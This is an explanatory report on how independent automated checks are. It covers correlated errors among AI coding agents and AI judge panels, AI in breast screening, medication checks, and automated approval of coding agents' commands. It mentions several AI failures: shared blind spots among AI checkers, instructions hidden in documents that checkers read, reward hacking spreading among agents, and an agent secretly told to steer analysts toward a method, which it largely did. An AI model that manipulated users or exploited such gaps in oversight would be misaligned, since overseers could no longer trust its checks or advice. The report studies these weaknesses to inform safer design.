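In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models and asked each to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 programs never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

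Many of the failures came from a single misunderstanding. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' agents.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million. However, one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of that 387. Without it, the average was about 173. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Nearly all the other groups failed on roughly the same 419 inputs. So voting was very good at overruling one bad program, but much less useful against a mistake that many programs shared.

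Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that programs written by 12 models did not fail independently across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%.

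About 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allowed. Part of the rise may come from the larger number of edge-case tests, which makes overlap easier to detect. Still, it would be unwise to assume that checks are most independent on unusual cases.

### When models give the same wrong answer

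Many checks on AI agents rely on another model's judgement rather than comparison with a known answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from more than 350 models to examine how similar such judgements are.

On one leaderboard of 71 models, each question had four answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the wrong answers. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

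Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. Certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models look alike, since they would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

The 60% figure also doesn't apply directly to checks that can only block or allow an action, because two such checks that are both wrong must have given the same answer. An organisation needs to know how often both are wrong, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

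Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. A company that uses one model to check another should expect the same problem.

Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers that models gave and found that more accurate models were more alike. Nogueira and colleagues instead compared which tests the models' programs failed, after allowing for how many each one failed, and found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Neither result is a good basis for predicting how independent the next generation of checkers will be.

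### Nine judges and thirty-two judges

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

The nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. Kohli's alternatives to a simple majority, which included giving more weight to the accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's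 actual score and the score predicted for independent judges.

An organisation might accept unanimous verdicts and send everything else to a person. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. People would review the other 681 items (68%), which contained 251 of the panel's 280 errors (90%), so disagreement is a useful signal. But the remaining 29 errors would be accepted without human review.

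Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three kinds of task and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli had found with nine judges. The panel did somewhat better by other measures. For example, it reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. That matters more for studying disagreement than for reaching a single correct verdict.

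Choosing different judges was more promising. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and tried replacing one or two members. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, they found a replacement that raised both accuracy and a measure of how varied the judges' errors were. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong models had been duplicating one another's judgments, so removing one did little harm.

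The accuracy gains were small, between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues chose each panel from thousands of candidates and scored it on the same items they had used to choose it, so some of the gain would probably disappear on new items. The more reliable finding is that the most accurate models don't necessarily make the best panel.

None of these panels was making safety decisions. Both studies deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. A model that sides with 40 people out of 100 on such an item has not made the same kind of error as a check that approves the deletion of a live database, and some of the "shared errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the human labellers did not choose. The results also combine misses with false alarms. They give good reason to doubt that nine AI judges provide nine independent opinions, but the figure of 2.2 is not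 suitable for use in a safety calculation.

### Looking for specific errors

A more basic limitation is that asking one model the same question many times gives a more precise estimate of its opinion without changing that opinion. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found that extra votes from one model soon stopped helping, and tried giving the model a different job instead.

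In mathematics, AI can produce far more solutions than experts have time to read, and most of its solutions to hard problems are invalid. *One-sided verification* addresses this problem by using software to discard as many invalid solutions as possible while strictly capping the share of valid ones it rejects.

Rejecting a valid solution is the worse error here because it could lose a discovery, while letting an invalid one through only wastes an expert's time. In most safety work, the opposite error is worse. Since the check is looking for invalid solutions, rejecting a valid one is a false alarm, though Nie and colleagues call it a false negative because they count valid solutions as positives. They therefore cap the false-alarm rate and accept whatever misses remain. A check on a coding agent's dangerous actions should normally cap the miss rate and accept whatever false alarms remain.

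The method has four steps:

1. The software splits a solution into parts, and then splits those parts again. A model, the *proposer*, examines the whole solution and each part, and lists specific errors that might make the solution invalid.
2. A second component, the *validator*, considers each proposed error separately, with the full solution in view. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each error.
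3. The software scores each proposed error by how often the validator called it serious. The solution's score is that of its worst error.
4. The software rejects solutions that score above a threshold and sends the rest to experts. The threshold is set so that the software rejects no more than, say, 5% of valid solutions.

Nie and colleagues compared this with taking 16 votes from the same model on whether the whole solution was valid. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that still reached the experts when the cap was 5%.

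| Problems | 16 votes | Proposer and validator | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam university competition | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify competition problems | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| First Proof research problems | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

On average, experts had 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than with voting, and 57% fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the validator to recognise serious errors. But if one research solution in 100 is valid, experts would still read about 40 solutions for each valid one they found with the trained validator, compared with about 68 with voting.

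Nie and colleagues' explanation for the improvement is that it is easier to judge whether a particular error is real than to decide whether a long argument is sound. When they gave the model pairs to rank on the research problems, it put the worse item first 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time for proposed errors. The improvement didn't come from using different models, because the same model proposed the errors and, before the extra training, validated them. It also didn't come simply from more computing, since the method beat voting on the research problems at every computing budget tested.

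The gains may be smaller than reported. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test problems, so the software might reject more than 5% of valid solutions on new problems. In the Putnam set, which produced the most impressive result, the valid solutions were official ones and the invalid solutions came from AI models, so the trained validator might have learned partly to recognise who wrote them. Its results on the other two sets, where it reduced the experts' reading by about 45% and 41%, are more convincing.

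The method has also found errors that mattered to mathematicians. With stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics papers it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main results held after corrections. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, it found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed.

A similar method might work for a coding agent. A proposer could suggest that a command deletes files the user never mentioned, and a validator could check that claim. But the software rejects only what the validator confirms, so it could let a real danger through if the validator wrongly dismissed it, just as the second stage of Claude Code's approval system cleared some actions that its first stage had correctly flagged. It would also miss any danger the proposer didn't think of. The company would need to base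 its threshold on missed dangers and accept more false alarms.

### How to make checkers less alike

Changing the wording of a prompt is easy but does very little to make failures more independent. Nogueira and colleagues asked models to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution, and the resulting programs' failures overlapped almost as much as before. When Li and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, many judges changed some of their answers. But in 86 of 91 comparisons, the new answers were more like the rest of the panel's than random changes would have been. In 37 of the 91, the panel's answers ended up more alike than before.

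Using models from different families helps more. In votes among five programs, it raised the benefit of voting from 24% to 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. But company names are a poor guide to which models to combine. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection between them. An organisation should test candidates on cases with known answers, then choose models that catch each other's errors.

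Checkers can also work from different information. One might see only the user's request and the command, while another sees which files the command would change. Ghanem also warns against giving checkers the same prompts, tools and document sources, because an attacker who hides an instruction in a shared document can reach every checker that reads it.

The simulated panel described earlier nearly always failed when its members shared faulty information, which suggests that giving checkers separate information could matter more than the choice of model. But every judge in the panel experiments received the same items, so the results don't show how much separate information would help. Checkers should probably not see each other's verdicts either. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that cheating spreads among AI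 agents working together.

Tests and formal proof checkers differ more fundamentally from a model's opinion. A test runs the program and compares the output with the right answer. Even if 18 models all make the same mistake in finding the smallest circle, a test with the right three points will expose it. Superficial changes, such as renaming parts of a program, also don't affect a test of what the program does, but they can affect a model's judgement. Ghanem cites a study in which renaming alone changed GPT-4's judgement of whether code was vulnerable in about one case in six, though GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may be steadier.

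A test misses faults on inputs that nobody tried. All 27 of the student programs passed 200 tests, yet 21 of them failed on at least one of the million inputs. The person writing the tests may also forget the same unusual case as the programmers. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues sensibly guarded against this by letting AI generate the test inputs but taking the expected answers from programs that people had written.

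A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so it rejects a faulty proof however persuasive it sounds. An accepted proof holds for every input its statement covers, including those no tester thought of. But software proven never to delete anything outside the project folder could still delete everything inside it.

Ghanem argues for such tools from how they work, not from measurements of how often they fail together with AI judges. Ghanem adds that people must still decide what the specification should require, which suggests a good use for a reviewer's limited time. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but a person who trusts the proof checker only has to read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses. If the statement is a rule about what an agent may do, one careful reading covers every command the rule applies to.

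## Clinical studies of software in place of a second human check

For decades, most European breast screening programmes have had two people check every case, and several have now tested software in place of some of that work. Their results include cancers that every check missed, a kind of error that most of the experiments so far could not measure. These cancers often cause symptoms within a few years, so researchers can eventually count them without relying on the checks themselves.

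Two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. If they disagree, other readers settle the case. British services call this step *arbitration*, and Scandinavian services call it a consensus meeting. Some services also use it when both readers want a recall. In the terms used earlier, either reader can flag a case, and arbitration is the second stage of a cascade.

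The second reader finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. The second reading also isn't always independent. In the Swedish region where Lång and colleagues work, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision.

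Software can take over some of this work in three ways.

| Role of the software | Who reads an image it rates low-risk | Who reads an image it rates high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | One person | One person, then arbitrators if the person disagrees with the software |
| Deciding how many people read each image | One person | Two people |
| Clearing low-risk images | Nobody | Two people |

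### A randomised trial in Sweden

The strongest evidence is about software used to decide how many people read each image. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. One group had ordinary double reading. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

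*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that using the software cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. There were only slightly more consensus meetings with the software (2,023) than without it (1,958), so most of the saved work didn't move there. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, and the number of false alarms was nearly the same (772 and 765).

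Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores. Radiologists were told to read each image before turning the marks on, but they could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence them. They hoped that, through the prevalence effect, radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on images where cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers where it was likely. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

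A higher detection count doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous cancers. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them raises the count but exposes her to needless treatment. The count also leaves out every cancer that nobody flagged.

*Interval cancers* are a better test. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years if there isn't one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Doctors usually find them because of symptoms, so they provide the outside source of correct answers that Afrin and Shihab proved a set of checks can't provide for itself. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so not all of them are reading errors. Some of the rest may have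 been invisible or not yet present, but random assignment should spread those about evenly between the groups.

The trial's final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The software narrowly met that standard, since the upper limit of the confidence interval corresponds to an 18% increase.

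ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That goes too far. The counts were 82 and 93, and if the software made no difference at all, a gap at least that large would still appear about four times in ten.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the software group and 73.8% in the other group, so the miss rate was 19.5% with the software and 26.2% without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in miss rates is statistically significant but harder to interpret than it looks, because doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the other, although the groups were almost the same size. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

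Some of those extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years of follow-up, in which case the women benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive tumours, and that the software did not find more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers most associated with needless treatment. This suggests that earlier diagnosis accounts for most of the extra cancers. The next round of screening should give a clearer answer, because cancers already found early won't be found then.

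MASAI introduced the scores, the marks and a new division of work together, so nobody yet knows how much each contributed to the gain. Lång told AuntMinnie, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team will run the software on the other group's images to see whether the scores changed how radiologists read. The trial also used one program and one type of X-ray machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

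A much larger German study of routine screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, also found more cancers with AI support (6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it). But radiologists chose when to use the software, so the women they used it for may have differed from the rest.

### Images that nobody reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist still looked at every image. In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*) used the same version of Transpara but treated every examination with a score of 1 to 7 as normal without anyone looking at it. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

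The trial had a *paired design*, in which all 31,301 women had their images assessed both by this method and by ordinary double reading.

| | Ordinary double reading | Software clears low-risk images |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Radiologists did 63.6% fewer readings and found 30 more cancers. Clearing an image can't reveal a cancer, so the gain must have come from the software's help with the images that radiologists did read. There were also about 220 more recalls, a relative increase of 14.8%. Elías-Cabot and colleagues had set a limit of 5%, so the method failed that part of the test.

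The results also depended on the type of image. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles, both stayed about the same, although radiologists did 65.5% fewer readings.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* breaks down the 252 cancers found in the trial. Both methods found 174 of them, only the new method found 54, and only ordinary double reading found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in examinations that the software had cleared without a radiologist reading them, 9 of which were tomosynthesis examinations. Two radiologists had read the other 13 with the software's help and had not recalled the women.

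The software therefore cleared about one known cancer for every 1,800 examinations. To find those 11, radiologists had to read all 19,917 cleared examinations twice, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. Among the examinations the software sent to them, they found one cancer for every 100 readings. A health service might reasonably decide that 3,600 readings is too many, given that an ordinary second reader finds an extra cancer about every 2,300 readings, but it would be basing that decision only on known cancers.

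A paired design is good for comparing two methods, because any difference in results must come from the methods and not from the women. It can't count the cancers that both methods miss, because those women are not recalled or biopsied. One could try to estimate that number from how many cancers both methods found. The new method found 174 of the 198 cancers that double reading found, or 88%. If the 228 cancers it found in total were also 88% of all those present, there would be about 259, and both methods would have missed about 7.

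That calculation assumes that the two methods miss cancers independently, which is unlikely because a faint tumour is hard for both software and radiologists to detect. At the Swedish rates, about 50 interval cancers would appear among 31,301 women, and perhaps 10 to 15 of those cancers would have shown highly suspicious signs at screening.

Following the women for two years would reveal many of the cancers that both methods missed, but those cancers count equally against both, so they wouldn't show which method is safer. Cancers that only one method found were diagnosed anyway, so nobody can tell how many would have become interval cancers under the other method. To learn whether leaving images unread leads to more interval cancers, researchers would have to assign women at random, as in MASAI.

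### More work for the arbitrators

Using software as the second reader replaces nearly half of all human readings at once. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist and the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But the software's readings differ from the first reader's more often than a second person's would, and people have to resolve those differences.

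In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) estimated this extra work for Google's mammography software. They simulated replacing the second reader with the software, using records of 115,973 women from five British screening services.

| | Two people | One person and software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line readings | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
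| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total time, in units of one ordinary reading | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The totals count each arbitration reading as five ordinary readings. If an arbitration reading took as long as ten ordinary ones, the saving would fall from 32% to 21%, and it would disappear only at about 25 ordinary readings. So the software almost certainly saves time overall, but it may not save time for the people who are hardest to replace. In services where radiographers can do first-line readings but not arbitration, the software could reduce radiographers' work while increasing radiologists' work.

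The increase in arbitrations also depends on local rules. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied the same software at two London centres. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already arbitrated every recall, they rose by 22%.

Kelly and colleagues' simulation had also predicted that at least 17.7% more cancers would be found. To test this, Warren and colleagues had 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 past cases. After arbitration, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. The detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the software and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

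Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of future interval cancers (those found between screenings), compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. Arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the software, and in 80 of those women, doctors found the cancer only between screenings or at the next screening, three years later.

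The arbitrators were not necessarily careless. About 93% of their cases had no cancer, and they correctly overruled 2,307 of the software's false alarms, about 25 for each of the 93 correct recalls they rejected. Experts had recorded the tumour's location in 84 of those 93 cases. In 36 of the 84, the software had marked only the wrong places, so an arbitrator who checked the marked places would have seen nothing wrong. In another 24, it had marked only the tumour. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which only the arbitrators could compare with the new ones.

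In these cases, the danger was that arbitrators would dismiss correct alarms, the opposite of automation bias. A more sensitive automated check improves the final result only if the person reviewing its alarms can recognise the real ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that the software should show fewer false marks, display its confidence in each mark, and take earlier images into account. They also suggest sending cases straight to recall when the software's confidence is very high, so that arbitrators could not overrule it.

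### How much of a radiologist's job is reading

Cutting readings by 44% reduces radiologists' total work by much less, because reading screening mammograms is a small part of their job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway. The centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist posts, and reading screening mammograms took up 6.5 of them, or 9%. Replacing one of the two readers with software would therefore save about 4.5% of the radiologists' total work.

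Reading an examination takes a median of 25 seconds, but Hovda and colleagues allowed a minute to avoid underestimating the time. They also allowed an hour of one radiologist's time for each woman recalled. On those figures, if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would require 4.6 more radiologist posts, while the software would save only about 3.3.

Under the same assumptions, the break-even recall rate is about 4.9%. A rise of 0.7 percentage points, as in AITIC, would cancel about two-fifths of the saving. A rise as small as MASAI's, which was not statistically significant, would cancel about a tenth. Anyone choosing a check mainly to save staff time should consider its false alarms at least as carefully as the readings it replaces. A service might still want software that saves no time if it finds more of the dangerous cancers early, and Hovda and colleagues think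 better detection may turn out to be its main benefit.

### Choosing a threshold

A screening service can use the same software to save time, find more cancers or do some of both. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 arrangements in the GEMINI study, using mammograms from 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. The researchers specified all 17 in advance, with different alarm thresholds for the software. Four of them show the range.

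| Use of the software | Human readings | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary double reading) | – | 106 | – |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −44% | 105 | −5.8% |
| Replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader see nothing wrong | −37% | 106 | −12.2% |
| The same, plus a human review of cases that only the software flagged | −31% | 117 | −0.8% |
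| Human review of cases that only the software flagged, with no reader replaced | +6% | 117 | +11.3% |

De Vries and colleagues' main arrangement, with 31% fewer readings and 11 more cancers detected, looks like the best compromise. However, the 31% assumes that one person reviews each case flagged only by the software. In the study, two or three people did, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19% respectively.

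Those reviews show how quickly returns diminish as a threshold becomes more sensitive. At the setting used in the clinic, reviewers examined 1,345 extra cases and found the 11 additional cancers. A stricter setting would have sent them 896 cases, including 10 of the 11. Reviewers found only one cancer in the other 449 cases. Those cases added little work because most reviews took less than half a minute, but in a field where each review takes an hour, the stricter setting would be much easier to justify.

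Only the extra reviews took place in the clinic. De Vries and colleagues simulated replacing second readers with the software's stored verdicts, so the results don't include any change in how first readers behave when no colleague will check the case afterwards. The study also has no figures yet for interval cancers, and its totals are small enough that one cancer more or less would change them noticeably.

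During the study, an old coding error made a session time out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so images from 4,992 women never reached the software. Every woman still had ordinary double reading, so none lost a check. If the software had already replaced the second reader, the service would have needed a way to notice the missing results and call in a person.

### Bar codes and second nurses

Hospitals have a similar choice when nurses give medicines. Many require a second nurse to check certain doses. Others have the nurse scan bar codes so that software can compare the medicine with the patient's prescription.

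Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied an American teaching hospital as it introduced scanning together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on wards with and without the system. Not counting doses given early or late, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Copying errors, which had affected 6.1% of prescriptions, disappeared, presumably because the electronic record made copying unnecessary rather than because copying was checked better.

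The wards weren't randomly assigned, and the study counted potential harm, not actual injuries. Chang, reviewing it for *The Hospitalist*, adds that the hospital already had electronic prescribing and bar codes in its pharmacy, so other hospitals might see different results. Hassink, Jansen and Helmons (2012), in *Effects of bar code-assisted medication administration (BCMA) on frequency, type and severity*, found that most studies report fewer errors with scanning, but researchers often don't check whether staff keep using it properly or whether the benefit lasts.

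The evidence for having a second nurse check medication is weaker. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* that nurses nearly always did the double-checks their hospital required, but rarely did them independently, as the second nurse usually already knew what the first had concluded. These "primed" checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

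In this study, also observational, Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). This suggests that a second nurse can help in the right circumstances. The nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to want the check, or those who asked for one may have been more careful anyway. Better experiments could separate these explanations, but there are few. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies of any kind, three of them randomised.

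None of these studies compared scanners directly with second nurses, and the hospitals and patients differed, so the error rates don't show how much better one is than the other. The likely reason for the contrast is that a scanner's reading of the label doesn't depend on what the nurse expects it to say, whereas a colleague who has just heard "that's five milligrams" is likely to see five milligrams. But if a doctor has prescribed a dose far too large for a small child, the scanner will confirm that the nurse is about to give the prescribed dose, while a second nurse might notice the mistake.

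### What makes these tasks suitable

Software has advantages in these tasks that it would lack in many others. Its inputs vary little, since a standard screening examination consists of the same four views and a bar code either matches the prescription or doesn't. In cancer screening, there is also no adversary trying to evade detection.

Even so, mammography software can fail when its inputs change. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London sites across two screening services, with thresholds based on images from about eight years earlier. The software flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The causes included newer X-ray machines and changes in how people read the images. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7%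 and 10%. They could spot the problem quickly because the software flagged too many women. If it had become less sensitive instead, they might have had to wait years for interval cancers to reveal the problem.

Screening services eventually learn which results were correct. Biopsies confirm or rule out cancer in women whose tests remain suspicious, and cancer registries record cases that screening missed. An organisation that automates the approval of payments or computer commands may have no similar record of what its checks missed.

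Researchers also had time to validate the software before relying on it. The developers of Transpara trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, and other researchers tried it on old screening records before MASAI began. The trial had a planned safety analysis after 80,000 women, with a minimum acceptable detection rate. Testing one version of one program took almost five years, from the first woman's screening to the final results. A company that updates its automated check every month would replace it more than fifty times in that period.

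## Automated approval of coding agents' actions in daily use

Anthropic introduced automated approval in Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August, less than five months later. Its case for the change includes no randomised trial on developers' own projects, so most of the evidence comes from the company's usage records and tests. The usage records cover what people do over months of real work when a program repeatedly prompts them for permission, which a laboratory study can't.

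### How the prompts lost their meaning

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users may have been paying less attention, but the agent's commands may also have improved, or the company may have changed how it counted.

Users' settings are clearer evidence. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, such as Python, though Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter rule is broader than it looks, because an agent can write a Python program that does almost anything, including deleting files, and then run it under the rule. Sixty-two percent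 of users had at some point either turned off prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff, who use its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python".

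A standing rule does roughly the job of a cascade's first stage by keeping routine commands away from the reviewer. But users wrote these rules to save themselves trouble, and the broadest ones let the commands that can do the most damage run without review.

People also loosen their supervision with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run automatically about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, so many seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This can work only if the user notices when the agent goes off track, which gets harder as commands become more complicated and several agents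 run at once.

Anthropic described the change as steadily growing trust, but the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explained it differently, saying that they clicked through familiar prompts, grew less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. Software that treats repeated approval as a preference could therefore grant permanent permissions because a tired person kept clicking "approve".

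*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had let all actions run without prompts. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt had displayed a command without making its effects clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so a user can read the prompt and still approve a harmful action. These counts don't measure how risky each way of working is, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

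### Why people push back on plans

The same users who refused 3% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, writes a plan and waits before it edits anything. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can then approve the plan or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Some of the rejections are probably requests for small revisions, so the two figures don't measure how often users catch danger. Still, a user normally has to read the plan and compare it with what they wanted before asking for a change.

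Users are well placed to judge whether a plan matches what they want, because it describes the work in ordinary language and one answer covers the whole task. To answer a permission prompt, the user has to work out the technical effects of a single command, usually while thinking about something else. Software can often work out those effects faster, but it can't take account of what the user wants unless the user has stated it.

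Most of the automated check's mistakes concerned the user's consent rather than the danger itself, which supports this division of labour. Users can make such mistakes less likely by stating their consent precisely, which the current version requires. For example, a user who tells the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a branch's shared history) must also name the branch to clear a block.

Users can set limits in the same way. If someone types "don't push", the check blocks matching actions until that person lifts the restriction. But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, so a limit can disappear along with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

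Asking people about plans also has a weakness, because the agent writes the plan and can argue for it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable methods, chosen at random, at four points in the analysis. The analysts used the method the agent favoured in 86% of decisions, when 50% would be expected if it had no influence. Even analysts who had already said they preferred the other method switched 60% of the time. Both methods were defensible, so these choices weren't errors, but someone who changes their mind this readily is a weaker check on a bad plan than a 39% rejection rate would suggest.

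Developers who scrutinise plans or finished code may not also scrutinise commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission prompts separately, and know little about whether the same developers are careful with both.

### The layers that replaced the prompts

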